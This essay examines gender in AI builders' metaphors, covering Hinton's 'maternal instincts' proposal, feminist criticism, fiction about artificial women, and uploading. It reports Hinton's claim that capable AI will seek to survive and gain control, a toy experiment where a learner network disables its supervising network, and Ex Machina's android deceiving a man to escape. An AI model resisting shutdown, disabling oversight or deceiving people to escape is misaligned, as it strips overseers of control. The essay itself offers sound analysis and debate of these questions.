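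Aristarkhova's own book is more favourable to technology than the phrase "auto-genetic desire" suggests. According to Triple Ampersand's *A Mother Is Never Enough for Life on Mars* (2026), *Hospitality of the Matrix* (2012) treats pregnancy as a mother's act of making space for another, and denies that this hospitality comes naturally to women. Her model for sharing the work with machines is the neonatal incubator, in which premature babies survive because of the often overlooked labour of nurses. She criticizes feminist writing that treats the machine as cold and alien. She therefore doesn't object to machines taking part in making a life, only to accounts that leave out the people who do the caring. Applied to AI, her objection would direct attention to the workers who write and grade the examples from which a system learns. Turing's image of the schoolmaster and Moravec's "children of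 our minds" both make these workers easy to forget.

### Hinton's maternal instincts

On 12 August 2025 Hinton told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that developers should build "maternal instincts" into AI. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports an interview from the month before, in which he compared current AI to a "cute tiger cub" and said that people who raise one had better be sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. The August proposal reversed the roles, with humans as the young and AI as the adult.

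Hinton argues that any capable AI agent will work out that it can't achieve anything if it is switched off, so it will try to stay alive and gain more control. Humans won't be able to restrain it by force, he says, because it will be much cleverer than they are. Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton compared such an AI to an adult who bribes a three-year-old with candy. Hinton then looked for a case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one and found only a baby and its mother. He told Zhao that evolution did a lot to make this possible: a mother can't bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, and she genuinely cares about it.

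A superintelligence could rewrite its own code and delete its concern for people. Hinton thinks it would not want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts turned off because they know the baby would suffer. If one AI mother did go bad, the others would have to restrain her, since humans could not.

This step is persuasive up to a point, because a being that really cares about someone has a reason to go on caring. But it depends on the designers getting the care right, and Hinton admitted at the conference that he did not know how to do that. The baby example is also weaker than it looks, because most people would hesitate to say that a baby controls its mother. It can make her get up at night, but it doesn't decide where the family lives or what it eats.

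Hinton repeated the proposal in 2026. BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* reports an April talk in Toronto where he hoped, on one of his slides, that AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". In October, according to ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026), he told the Starmus festival in Tenerife that we should think of AIs as our mothers, not as our ridiculous assistants. By then he had combined the tiger and mother metaphors, arguing that we can't get rid of the tiger because AI is too useful, so the sensible course is to turn it into a mother.

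Researchers still have no dependable method for doing so (IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026). *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) describes a very small-scale attempt, based on the principle that "before a machine can be a mother, it has to be a child". In its simulated world, people get thirsty, and a "child" network can either bring them water or earn a reward by doing its own task. A "mother" network judges the child's proposed actions and steps in when they would cause harm. The child learns to reproduce the mother's judgements. The mother then leaves, and a veto blocks any action that the child's learned measure rates as too harmful. In tests covering water and speech, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

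That result holds in a world with 27 possible roles, where the designer has defined harm in advance. It also does not test Hinton's most important claim. The child keeps caring because the veto and the rules for updating the network are protected, and Balogh says he has no general result on whether it would choose to keep them. He does work out that a child able to switch the mother off during its upbringing will do so when caring brings too little reward compared with its own task. The supervising network could be called a "teacher" instead of a "mother" without changing the mathematics.

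Other researchers have come to the language of upbringing from the technical side. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses Brian Christian's argument that attempts to align AI with human wishes have been moving towards something like caregiving. Programmers first wrote out the behaviour by hand, then designed rewards, then let systems learn from demonstrations and finally from people's stated preferences. Hinton told Zhao that he would not teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers and that developers should be as careful about training data. These comparisons cast humans as the parents, which is hard to reconcile with casting them as the babies, though a person can raise a child who later looks after them.

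### Replies from Li and feminist critics

Li answered Hinton at the same conference a day later. Speaking "as a mother, as an educator and as an inventor", she told CNN that he had framed the problem in the wrong way, and that no one should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. She objects to the role his picture gives humans, which Futurism's *Mommy Issues* summed up as "idiot babies". Hinton could reply that if superintelligence is coming, humans won't be in charge anyway, and a kind mother is the best they can hope for. Li does not accept that premise. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she again called AI "a tool" in August 2026. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what AI will become rather than about motherhood.

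Feminist commentators criticized Hinton's maternal metaphor. Rogelberg (2025), in *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models*, jokes that Freud would like a word with Hinton, and describes his plan as giving AI the qualities of "traditional femininity". Boran (2026), in *AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, calls the proposal sexist in effect, if perhaps not in intent, because it treats care as feminine and women's self-sacrifice as natural. *AI does not need "Mothers". It needs maturity* (2025) criticizes the field for dismissing ethics as "soft" for decades, then suddenly wanting to "feminize care" once things went wrong.

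Hinton had anticipated part of this criticism. He told Zhao that technology bosses imagine AI as a very intelligent executive assistant, "probably female", who does the work while they take the credit. He called the wish to stay in control "a sort of classic male view of the world", as a feminist critic of mastery might. But his alternative, an AI mother, has a similar problem. Boran quotes him as saying that you can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". An assistant can also resign, while Hinton's AI mother can't in practice, because her designers will have made sure that she never wants to.

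Critics with very different politics have also attacked the idea of an instinct. Boran says the concept of maternal instinct is itself shaky. The journalist Chelsea Conaboy argued in *Mother Brain* (2022) that parents become attached to babies largely by looking after them, and that this work changes fathers' brains too. From the religious right, WORLD's *AI is not your mom* objects that selflessness makes no practical sense, so a person has to choose it "again and again". If either account is correct, Hinton cannot use motherhood as an example of built-in care. Conaboy's account might suit him better than his own, because a trained system also acquires its habits by practice. But then there would be no reason to call the result maternal.

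Drawing on the philosopher Paul Thagard, Boran further objects that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, so a machine could at best simulate it, and the simulation might not last when incentives change. Hinton could answer that he needs only dependable behaviour, whatever produces it. But evolution made mothers dependable through hormones and an aversion to their babies' crying. The example therefore shows that such care is possible for mammals, but it gives engineers little guidance on how to reproduce it in machines without those mechanisms.

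Hinton's proposal is awkward for anyone who thinks AI builders always leave mothers out, because it gives the mother the most powerful role. Hinton can be criticized for treating motherhood as a mechanism for engineers to copy. It is harder to defend the stronger criticism that his proposal is auto-genetic desire in its purest form, because men would be building their own mother. Hinton does say that we would build her as evolution built ours, but if a machine child and a machine mother are both evidence of the same wish, it is hard to think of a family metaphor that would count against it. Boran herself doubts that gender is the root of the trouble. She thinks a few rich companies would produce much the same systems if most of their staff were women.

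### Talking about doom

People who worry about AI have an insider vocabulary, as the nuclear strategists did. "P(doom)", written in the notation of probability theory, is a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. "Takeoff", which may be "fast" or "slow", is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Cohn asked what position the strategists could speak from when they used their language, and what was hard to say in it.

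"P(doom)" is a poor euphemism. The strategists' term "collateral damage" concealed dead people, whereas "doom" exaggerates if anything. People who give a P(doom) figure would also normally be among those who die. Hinton connected the risk to his own family when The Telegraph asked him in October 2026 whether he was afraid. According to IBTimes UK, he replied, "Yes, because I have children."

Hinton also uses numbers to alarm. Jensen Huang, the head of chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction as unscientific and harmful. Hinton answered, in an interview with The Guardian summarized by Ajker Patrika, that nobody would board a bus with a 10 percent chance of crashing, and that he uses the figure to convey that the risk is serious. The two disagree about whether the alarm is justified, but both assume the number causes it.

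Quoting a p(doom) does create some distance, because a percentage alone omits what would happen, by when, and who would be responsible. Hinton's figures, for example, cover different outcomes and periods. In July 2025 he gave a 20 percent chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years, while BetaKit reports his figure for extinction within 30 years as 10 to 20 percent, which he lowered in Toronto to "optimistically" under 15. A bare probability sounds like a weather forecast, even when the speaker works at a company that could stop what it is doing. Cohn's strategists forgot that they were possible victims, whereas an AI builder who gives a p(doom) speaks as a possible victim but may easily forget that he is also one of the people responsible.

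"Takeoff" is closer to the language Cohn studied. Passengers normally want a takeoff, and the word calls to mind the aircraft rather than the people underneath it. It focuses on the machine's ability, much as Krauthammer focused on the missiles. Yet the word can also serve people who warn that a fast takeoff would leave governments and researchers no time to react. "AI winter", the name for periods when research funding dries up, is a purer example of the language Cohn studied. Jansen traces it to "nuclear winter", the idea that smoke from burning cities could darken and chill the earth after a nuclear war, so AI researchers were using an image of mass death to describe the loss of their grants.

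Alarm can be as useful to its speakers as reassurance was to the strategists. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera who once led Google Brain, argued at Ai4 in August 2026 that leading laboratories stir up fear so that lawmakers will restrict the free models competing with theirs. Li added that fear doesn't help policymakers make rational policy. Hinton, on the same stage, said that every industry would like to escape regulation, and that AI companies had spent heavily to make people think of regulation as a brake when it is really a steering wheel. They disagreed partly about which metaphors the public should accept, but none of them offered evidence of how those metaphors affect listeners.

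Cohn at least had a year of observation to support her argument. To study AI builders, a researcher could follow new employees at a laboratory, ask them on arrival what they fear and what they would refuse to do, and ask again once they use "p(doom)" and "takeoff" without thinking.

### Bombs and learners

The comparison with nuclear weapons is strongest for the people involved. Both fields have been mostly male, and Boran describes AI's builders as a narrow, highly privileged group concentrated in a few companies. Both fields also involve rivalry. Cohn's strategists planned against the Soviet Union, and AI research at American universities relied on Defense Department money for much of the Cold War. In remarks reported by HuffPost's *El Nobel que dejó Google avisa*, Hinton says companies are now racing to build the most intelligent AI they can and putting no effort into what else such beings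 will be like.

Some AI builders have compared themselves with Robert Oppenheimer. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that when people used to ask how he could work on something so dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it, though by then he had stopped saying this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, pointed out to the same newspaper that he and Oppenheimer share a birthday. Such remarks are evidence of how these men see their place in history, but they do not show that AI and nuclear weapons are alike. Nuclear comparisons can also serve sober purposes. Li used one at Ai4 to argue about regulation, noting that physicists publish their science openly while governments control uranium.

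The comparison between AI and the bomb is weakest on birth imagery. A bomb learns nothing, so calling it a baby is purely a figure of speech. Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and correct it rather than writing out what it will do, and its abilities develop over time, sometimes in ways they did not expect. The system is unlike a child in many respects, including having no body, but its learning gives male and female researchers alike a reason to use the word that the men at Los Alamos did not have. A critic who wants to explain the AI metaphors by envy must therefore show that this likeness doesn't fully account for them. Jokes like the one about hoping for a boy and not a girl would be good evidence, because learning can't explain them.

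The other large difference is that Gusterson's weapons designers were mostly sure nobody would use what they made, whereas Hinton and Bengio say publicly that their field could end in human extinction. The contrast is less sharp with the physicists who built the first bombs, some of whom founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1945 to warn people about them. Voicing fear in public also does not show that the language is harmless. Cohn's own fear faded as she became fluent, and an AI researcher's fear could fade in the same way even if the researcher kept quoting the same p(doom).

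## Male inventors and artificial women in fiction and film

Feminist critics often read AI builders' talk of mind children alongside a much older plot in which a man makes a living being by himself, often an ideal woman, and then loses control of it or destroys it. In the coda to *Artificial Women*, Julie Wosk surveys many such creations, from sex dolls and clockwork musicians to robot housewives and military commanders. Critics who cite these stories suggest that the wish behind them is old and widespread, and that AI builders have inherited it.

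Many accounts begin with Pygmalion, whose story the Roman poet Ovid tells in the *Metamorphoses*. Pygmalion is a sculptor on Cyprus who despises the women around him and lives alone. He carves an ivory woman, falls in love with her and brings her presents. When he prays to Venus for a wife like the statue, the ivory comes to life. They marry and have a child, Paphos. Ovid gives the woman no name or dialogue, which makes her a clear example of a woman who exists to suit a man. But Pygmalion never loses control of her, and he doesn't create life without women, since a goddess animates the statue and the woman bears the child.

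### Victor Frankenstein and the female creature

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), unlike in Ovid's story, the act of creation leads to disaster. Victor Frankenstein, a student, builds a creature out of dead bodies, brings it to life and runs from it in disgust. The creature, whom everyone rejects, kills Victor's young brother, his closest friend and his bride. In *Usurping the Female*, Mellor (1988) argues that Victor has stolen women's control over reproduction, and with it their main source of cultural power. She cites his claim to have "pursued nature to her hiding places" and his nightmare, after the creature wakes, in which his fiancée turns into his mother's corpse in his arms.

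Mellor's best evidence is a later scene, in which the creature asks for a mate and promises that the two of them will leave human society for good. Victor starts to build her on an island in Orkney, then worries that she might be more malignant than the male. She has promised nothing herself, and might refuse to keep an agreement made before she existed. The two might hate each other, or she might prefer ordinary men. If they did get on, their children might one day threaten the whole human race. Victor tears the half-finished body to pieces. Mellor concludes that his underlying fear is of female sexuality, and she compares the destruction to a rape.

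Victor certainly dreads a woman with a will of her own, and the next morning he feels almost as if he had mangled a living person. But the first creature has already killed, so he would also have reason to fear a second one of either sex. Mellor also goes beyond the text when she says he fears that the female would use her strength to rape men. He only imagines her turning to them for their beauty. In Literary Review, Doura found Mellor's explanation of the novel's sexual ambiguity "convoluted, though stimulating".

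Whatever Victor's motives are, Shelley doesn't share his fantasy, and the best-known story of a man who makes life without a woman is a criticism of him. Mellor calls it a feminist novel that portrays his desire as horrible and self-destructive. He cannot work and love at the same time, so he makes the creature eight feet tall just because small parts would slow him down, and he accepts none of a parent's duties towards it. Shelley contrasts him with the De Laceys, a poor family who share their work equally and look after one another. She also knew the dangers of childbirth. Her mother, the feminist Mary Wollstonecraft, had died from complications of giving birth to her, and Shelley had lost a baby in 1815. The Common Reader's *Of Woman Born* uses the lives of Shelley's parents and children to explain how she thought about birth.

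### Machine women from Villiers to del Rey

The inventor in Villiers de l'Isle-Adam's novel *The Future Eve* (1886) is a fictional Thomas Edison. His friend Lord Ewald loves the beauty of a singer, Alicia Clary, but can't bear her mind. Edison offers him an android copy of her, called Hadaly, who speaks through recordings on a phonograph inside her. To persuade Ewald, Edison opens a drawer containing the wig, false teeth, make-up and padding of Evelyn Habal, a woman who had captivated another of his friends. If these things made her alluring, he reasons, a machine can be alluring too. That friend killed himself, and his abandoned wife, Mrs Anderson, a mother of two, had a breakdown. Her spirit brings Hadaly to life, which the machinery alone could not do.

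In *The Vamp and the Machine*, an essay on Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*, Huyssen says the novel strongly influenced Thea von Harbou when she wrote the book on which the film was based. He notes that eighteenth-century mechanics built male and female androids in roughly equal numbers, but later writers preferred machine women. He thinks that once people began to fear machines, men recast that fear as fear of female sexuality. The conjecture is interesting, but it rests mainly on a handful of novels and stories, and Frankenstein's creature, the most famous artificial being of the period, is male.

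In *Metropolis*, a young woman called Maria preaches patience to the workers, who live underground beneath the towers of the rich. The inventor Rotwang has built a female robot, and Fredersen, the master of the city, tells him to give it Maria's face so that it can sow discord among the workers. The false Maria dances half-naked for an audience of rich men, then incites the workers to wreck the machines, which floods their homes while their children are still inside. The workers burn her at the stake, and her flesh disappears to reveal the metal underneath.

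Huyssen argues that this plot replaces threatening technology with a threatening woman. Early in the film, Fredersen's son has a vision of a great machine as a god that eats workers. By the end, the danger is a seductress, and the workers burn her and then make peace with the man who owns the machines. The order of the scenes supports Huyssen's account of what the plot does, whatever Lang or von Harbou intended.

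Huyssen also describes the robot as "the male phantasm of a creation without mother". That fits less well, because Rotwang has to capture the real Maria and drain her to bring the robot to life. Huyssen adds that the film never explains why the robot is female, but restorers have since put back scenes that do explain it, which distributors cut soon after the premiere. Rotwang loved a woman called Hel, who left him for Fredersen and died giving birth to Fredersen's son, and he built the robot to replace her. He is grieving for a mother rather than wishing to do without one. Von Harbou, herself a woman, gives Rotwang a more general reason in her novel, one that could sum up the whole critique: every "man-creator makes himself a woman".

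These inventors also have help, since Venus, Mrs Anderson and Maria each provide the life that the man cannot. Aristarkhova's auto-genetic desire can therefore be found only in how the men see their work, because the plots contradict that view. The stories more consistently show a man relying on a woman and taking the credit.

Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy", published in Astounding Science Fiction in December 1938, is gentler. Phil and Dave, two bachelors who have fallen out with their girlfriends, order a household robot "in a girl-modeled case" and name her after Helen of Troy. Helen falls in love with Dave after being left alone with romantic broadcasts and Phil's sentimental novels. Dave lectures her on her station in life, starts drinking and leaves, but eventually marries her. The two men give her wrinkles and grey hair so that she seems to age with him. When Dave dies, she asks Phil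 to switch her off.

Beverly Friend called Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" "a blatant statement of woman as mere appendage to man". The ending supports her reading, since Helen wants to stop existing when her husband dies. In 1993, Dominick Grace thought del Rey was being more ironic. He pointed out that the men are childish and that Phil, the narrator, admits to adolescent tastes, so Helen could be a warning about machines that men build to satisfy sexist fantasies. An essay in Strange Horizons discusses both readings and describes it as surprisingly easy to take Helen's side. But del Rey gives the men what they want and doesn't punish them for it. Friend saw the next step in Ira Levin's *The Stepford Wives* (1972), where the men of a town kill their wives and replace them with docile robots.

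### *Ex Machina*

Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina* (2014) moves the plot into the technology industry. Nathan Bateman, head of the search company Blue Book, lives on an estate reachable only by helicopter. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week judging whether a robot called Ava is conscious. She has a woman's face and a partly transparent mechanical body, and she talks to Caleb through a glass wall. During power cuts, when the cameras are off, she tells him not to trust Nathan. Caleb is falling for her when he learns that Nathan means to wipe her memory and build a better model. Nathan reveals that the real test was whether Ava could use Caleb to escape, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Kyoko, Nathan's silent robot servant, stabs him. He destroys her, and Ava kills him. Ava covers her body with skin from earlier models, leaves Caleb locked in and takes the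 helicopter that has come for him.

Caleb's discoveries support the view that the film attacks its inventor. In old recordings, he sees a captive robot demand to leave and beat her arms to pieces against the door. He also finds the bodies of other models in Nathan's bedroom wardrobes. In *Who Makes AI?* (2023), Cave, Dihal and colleagues present a case study of Nathan, noting that he forces his robots to have sex with him and that his wealth and genius free him from social norms. Garland also makes him vain. Caleb remarks that a conscious machine would belong to the history of gods, and Nathan later remembers this as Caleb calling him a god.

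Caleb is open to criticism too. He sees himself as Ava's rescuer, but when he asks whether her face was based on his pornography searches, Nathan doesn't deny it. On this reading, Ava's decision to abandon Caleb makes sense because he wanted the woman Nathan had designed for him. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a review of research, reports that some scholars class Ava among "feminist robots", who begin as a man's ideal and end by leaving or killing him. Wosk mentions feminist theorists who think Ava rejects patriarchal control to survive.

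Others think the film repeats what it criticizes. In *Do Androids Dream of AGI?*, Portella (2026) includes it among influential works whose themes he says "reek of misplaced class anxiety and stale misogynistic fantasies", though he doesn't examine its scenes. Huyssen observed that the camera in Lang's *Metropolis* keeps putting the viewer in the position of the men, most obviously when the false Maria dances and the screen fills with staring male eyes. A critic could make a similar case about *Ex Machina*. Caleb watches on a monitor as Ava undresses, and the audience watches with him. When she puts on her new skin, she stands naked in front of mirrors, and the camera lingers on her although Nathan is dead. She escapes by deceiving a man who desires her, much as the false Maria manipulates the workers.

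Kyoko is harder to defend as a feminist figure. She never speaks, and she serves food, has sex and dances when Nathan wants her to. She looks East Asian, as does the discarded robot whose skin Ava takes. Ava goes out into the world as a white woman, while Kyoko, who helped her, lies broken on the floor.

The two readings are compatible. The plot leaves little doubt that Nathan is a villain, but a director can condemn a man for making women to look at and still invite the audience to look at them. Huyssen thought *Metropolis* exposed the convention it used because it showed the men's eyes as well as the woman's body. Garland's defenders could similarly argue that the monitor makes viewers notice that they are spying with Caleb. Close reading cannot establish whether audiences do notice this.

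### Counting AI scientists on screen

A critic can choose films that suit an argument, so Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal, Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney instead counted the AI scientists in 1,413 popular or influential films from 1920 to 2020, selected by revenue or prizes. Barker adds in *How do you picture AI scientists?* that they drew on lists from The Guardian, Science and Wired UK, among others, and coded characters' gender by their pronouns. AI featured in 142 of the films, and 86 of these showed or referred to a total of 116 AI scientists or engineers. Because the researchers defined AI as "autonomous technology", they included *Metropolis* but left out films about Frankenstein's creature.

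Of the 116 figures, 107 were male and nine (8 percent) were female. The male total includes nine corporations with male leaders and ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs. The female total includes an alien and an emoji who runs a company. The proportion is similar among the humans alone, with 88 men and seven women. The first woman is Frau Farbissina in the 1997 comedy *Austin Powers*. Three of the women work for a man, and two more are the wife and the daughter of a male genius. Cave and colleagues count three women who die or sacrifice themselves for the plot in their paper, but four in their blog post, also called *Who Makes AI?*. The higher number is right, since their case study of *Transcendence* describes Evelyn Caster sacrificing herself to shut down an AI made from her husband's mind.

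The study compares the 8 percent on screen with the 22 percent of real AI professionals who are women. That is a little unfair to recent films, because the 22 percent is a modern figure, while the films go back a century and six of the nine female figures appear in films from 2013 or later. Other scientists on screen make a better comparison. The study cites the Geena Davis Institute, a research group on gender in the media, which found that women were 8.6 percent of characters in computer science and 2.4 percent of those in engineering. Women therefore seem to be about as scarce in AI films as in computing on screen generally. *Frankenstein 2.0*, an article about synthetic biologists in film, describes surveys from the second half of the twentieth century in which people pictured scientists as almost always male and working alone. The shortage of women in AI films may owe more to this stereotype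 than to any special fantasy about creating minds.

Cave and colleagues also coded 38 of the 116 scientists as geniuses, all but one of them male, and 14 as child prodigies. A corporation produced the AI in 32 films, and the military did so in ten. In the category closest to the Pygmalion plot, a man makes a human-like AI to fulfil his own desires. The paper describes these cases as "19, or 22%" of films in one place and of male engineers in another, and the percentage fits either the 86 films or the 88 human men. Nine of these creators replace someone they have lost, five build an ideal lover and six copy themselves. That makes 20, so one case was presumably counted twice.

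They call this "womb envy" and cite the mathematician James Lighthill, whose 1973 survey of AI research mentioned the idea in passing. The label suits few of the cases. A man who rebuilds his dead wife is grieving, and a man who builds a girlfriend wants sex or company. McInerney separates the cases more carefully in the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, using "womb envy" for the lone genius who creates in his own image and "god complex" for raising the dead and making obedient women. By her division, a century of popular AI films contains about six cases of womb envy and about as many ideal women. Including the Frankenstein films would add to the womb envy cases. Still, the plot that critics treat as typical is much less common in this sample than AI made by a company.

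### What the stories show about builders

A story is evidence of what its author imagined and what a publisher or studio expected people to pay for, but not of what engineers want. Nor do stories about male inventors and artificial women always express what men want, since women have written them too, and often make the inventor look bad. In M. L. Campbell's *Automatic Maid-of-All-Work* (1893), which Wosk discusses in *Paradoxes of Perfection*, a wife describes the electric maid her husband invented. It cooks and scrubs, but it also lifts people off their feet, swings an axe and chases a policeman. In C. L. Moore's *No Woman Born* (1944), a scientist called Maltzer puts the brain of Deirdre, a performer, into a metal body after a fire. He declares that she is no longer female and will fail on stage, but she performs anyway and the audience loves her.

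A resemblance between a character and a real founder is also weak evidence that technology founders learned their ambitions from films. Nathan runs a search company and trains his machines on data he has taken without permission, which will remind many viewers of real firms, but Garland could have copied those details from the industry.

Showing that a work influenced AI's builders requires a builder who names it, and preferably some sign of what he took from it. In the university's account of the study, Cave claims that Musk and others deliberately based their "genius" personas on characters such as Iron Man, but he gives no source. Jon Favreau, who directed *Iron Man*, wrote in 2010 that Musk had been a model for the film's hero, so some of the influence ran the other way. Sam Altman did cite a film when he posted "her", the title of a romance between a man and his operating system, on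 the day in May 2024 that OpenAI demonstrated a talking assistant. The post shows that he saw the comparison as good publicity, but not that the film gave the company the idea. Vinge links fiction and forecasting more clearly, since he wrote both, but his essay on the singularity is about runaway intelligence, not ideal women.

Portella suggests that the myth of an all-powerful, humanlike machine may attract powerful people because "they all watched the same movies", but he names no AI builder who has said so. Many people who never worked on AI watched those films too, so the films could be at most part of the explanation.

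Fiction may matter more to the public than to AI laboratories. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* considered science fiction the strongest influence on how people see AI. In *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022) warn that the genre's technical inaccuracies may make it a poor basis for serious discussion, but think it can help researchers understand how people might react to new systems.

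Films could also affect who builds AI, which is the main worry of Cave and colleagues. They cite experiments by Lin Bian and others in which messages that a field requires brilliance reduced women's interest in it. Films that present AI as work for male geniuses might have the same effect. The study also cites a survey in which 63 percent of women in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, had been a role model for them. That is weaker evidence, because the women were looking back on careers they had already chosen, and one of the survey's publishers was 21st Century Fox, whose studio made the series. The argument about recruitment doesn't depend on womb envy, though, because films could help keep AI a mostly male field whatever the men in it want.

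## Escape from the body

Pygmalion and Victor Frankenstein wanted to make a living body. Some people who write about superintelligence want to leave theirs. They hope for uploading, the transfer of a person's mind from the brain to a computer, and for digital immortality, in which copies of the mind outlast any one body. A feminist argument against this hope has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Western thinkers have long associated the mind with men and the body with women.
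2. Uploading promises a mind without a body.
3. So the promise repeats an old flight from what the culture treats as female.

Lloyd's history of reason is good evidence for the first premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. A man dying of cancer may want to leave his body because it is killing him, and he would want this just as much in a culture that thought of bodies as male. A critic who calls his wish a flight from the feminine needs evidence that he wants to escape his body partly because bodies are associated with women.

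### Bordo on Descartes

The philosopher Susan Bordo gave the best-known account of this escape from the body in *The Cartesian Masculinization of Thought* (1986). The paper interprets René Descartes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who divided the world into minds, which think, and matter, which only takes up space. In his *Meditations*, Descartes doubts everything he can and then argues his way back to certainty. At first he can trust a conclusion, such as that two and two make four, only while he is attending to it. He needs God to guarantee that it remains true when he thinks about something else. Bordo compares this to the psychologist Jean Piaget's finding that for a young child, an object out of sight no longer exists.

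Bordo explains Descartes's anxiety using the psychologist Margaret Mahler's theory that children become individuals by separating from their mothers and never quite stop longing for the lost union. In her account, medieval Europeans felt at home in a universe they pictured as a living mother, and the scientific revolution took that universe away. One way to bear a separation is to act as if you chose it, and Descartes did so. He blamed his errors on infancy, when the body "swamped" the mind and he thought the stars were as small as candles, and he therefore resolved to start again with reason as his only parent. Bordo calls this a "father of oneself" fantasy, a phrase she takes from the critic Norman O. Brown. In this fantasy, nature changes from a mother into dead matter for Descartes to measure.

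Bordo connects Descartes's philosophy with the history of his time, drawing partly on Easlea's earlier book on witch-hunting. Between 1550 and 1650, courts tried women as witches and men began to take over from midwives. Some scientists came to believe that God had placed every future human being, already formed, in Adam's semen, which left women only as containers. These facts are good evidence that many men feared women's fertility, but not that this fear shaped the *Meditations*. Descartes had other reasons for doubt, since the senses do mislead people and the new astronomy had shown that scholars had been wrong about the heavens for centuries.

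Bordo is more cautious than some who cite her. In a footnote she calls the psychology of infancy a "hermeneutic aid", or a help in interpretation, and says she is making no general claim that cultures develop as children do. She uses "masculine" to mean "a cognitive style" based on detachment, which anyone can adopt. Her article therefore offers a way to read Descartes, but it can't establish his motives, let alone those of today's programmers.

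Separating mind from body could also help women. In 1673 François Poulain de la Barre, a follower of Descartes, argued that the mind has no sex, so women could study and hold office as well as men. Bordo might answer that this offered women equality only if they learned to think in the detached style. Even with that condition, the offer was valuable to women in 1673.

### Moravec's robot surgeon

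Moravec also imagined how the human parents of his mind children might keep up with them. In *After Life* (1989), which he adapted from *Mind Children*, a patient lies awake on an operating table with only the skull numb. A robot surgeon opens the skull and rests a hand containing microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the first few millimetres of tissue, and the surgeon writes a program that behaves like the tissue.

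The patient can test the program by pressing a button. While the button is down, electrodes replace the scanned layer's signals to the rest of the brain with the program's output. If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the scanned cells and moves down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer beside the table. The surgeon lifts out the hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient wakes in a new body "of the style, color, and material of your choice".

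The patient can now think a thousand times faster and travel between planets as a laser message. Backup copies make permanent death "highly unlikely". This resembles what Bordo describes, because the patient arranges a second birth on chosen terms and treats the first body as waste. Nobody has to nurse the patient afterwards, and Moravec doesn't mention who will keep the computers running.

Moravec states a different reason for leaving the body. He expects machines to overtake people anyway, and he doesn't want to spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in "baby-talk". He first considers genetic engineering but rejects it because protein is fragile and neurons are slow. He also rejects transplanting the brain into a robot, because the patient would keep the brain's limited intelligence. His complaints are about speed and capacity, and nothing in the article suggests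 that he associates these failings with women, though a critic might still call his competitiveness masculine.

The end of the article also does not fit the masculine ideal of self-sufficiency well. Moravec expects uploaded people to exchange and merge memories until they "remember mostly other people's experiences" and individual identity loses its present meaning.

AI builders still talk about moving minds into machines. In 2025 Musk predicted that Tesla's robots would house human consciousness, which would give people another body, as in Moravec's scenario. Other promises about death don't involve leaving the body. In April 2025 Hassabis told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that AI might bring the end of disease within reach in about a decade. If it did, people would keep their bodies for longer, so the argument about escape does not apply to him.

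### Hayles on information without a body

Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who also trained as a chemist, saw Moravec's scenario as a nightmare. In *How We Became Posthuman*, Hayles (1999) describes the operation as "a kind of cranial liposuction" and asks how an intelligent man could think a mind would survive it unchanged. She answers with a history of how scientists came to treat information as separate from the material that carries it.

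In 1948 the engineer Claude Shannon defined information by probability. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit, whether it arrives on paper or by wire and whatever it means to the reader. Donald MacKay, a British researcher, wanted to define information by the change it makes in the receiver's mind, but nobody could measure that. Shannon's definition won because engineers could use it. He often warned against applying it to communication in general, but others went much further. The mathematician Norbert Wiener suggested in the 1950s that it was theoretically possible to telegraph a human being. Weiss's *Posthuman Pleasures* summarizes Moravec's later view that a person is essentially the pattern and process in the head, not the machinery supporting them.

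Hayles objects that information "must always be instantiated in a medium". That is true, but Moravec can agree, since he moves the mind from one physical medium to another. Her objection works against him only if a human mind needs a human body in particular. She argues for something close to this when she writes that evolution shaped the body over a very long time and that this history, which intelligent machines lack, affects "every level of thought and action". This is a good reason to expect an upload to differ from the person on the operating table, but Hayles has not yet shown why the surgeon's program could not reproduce the effects of that history along with everything else in the brain.

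Hayles brings gender into her argument through the self-owning individual whom transhumanists want to upgrade. Feminist theorists had pointed out that liberal philosophers claimed to describe everyone while taking a white European man as their model. Hayles adds that treating the body as a possession let them ignore differences of sex and race. She thinks Moravec gives this individual a further privilege, immortality. Her reading describes Moravec's patient choosing a new body quite well, but not the later merging of memories.

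One of Hayles's examples shows that women can also pursue the ideal of mastering the body. She draws on Gillian Brown's study of anorexia, in which a sufferer describes her body as a kingdom where she is "the absolute dictator". Brown interprets the illness as a struggle for a self that does not depend on bodily desires. If Brown is right, the ideal can do great harm to women who adopt it, which supports calling it masculinist. But if women hold the ideal too, holding it does not show that a person is afraid of women.

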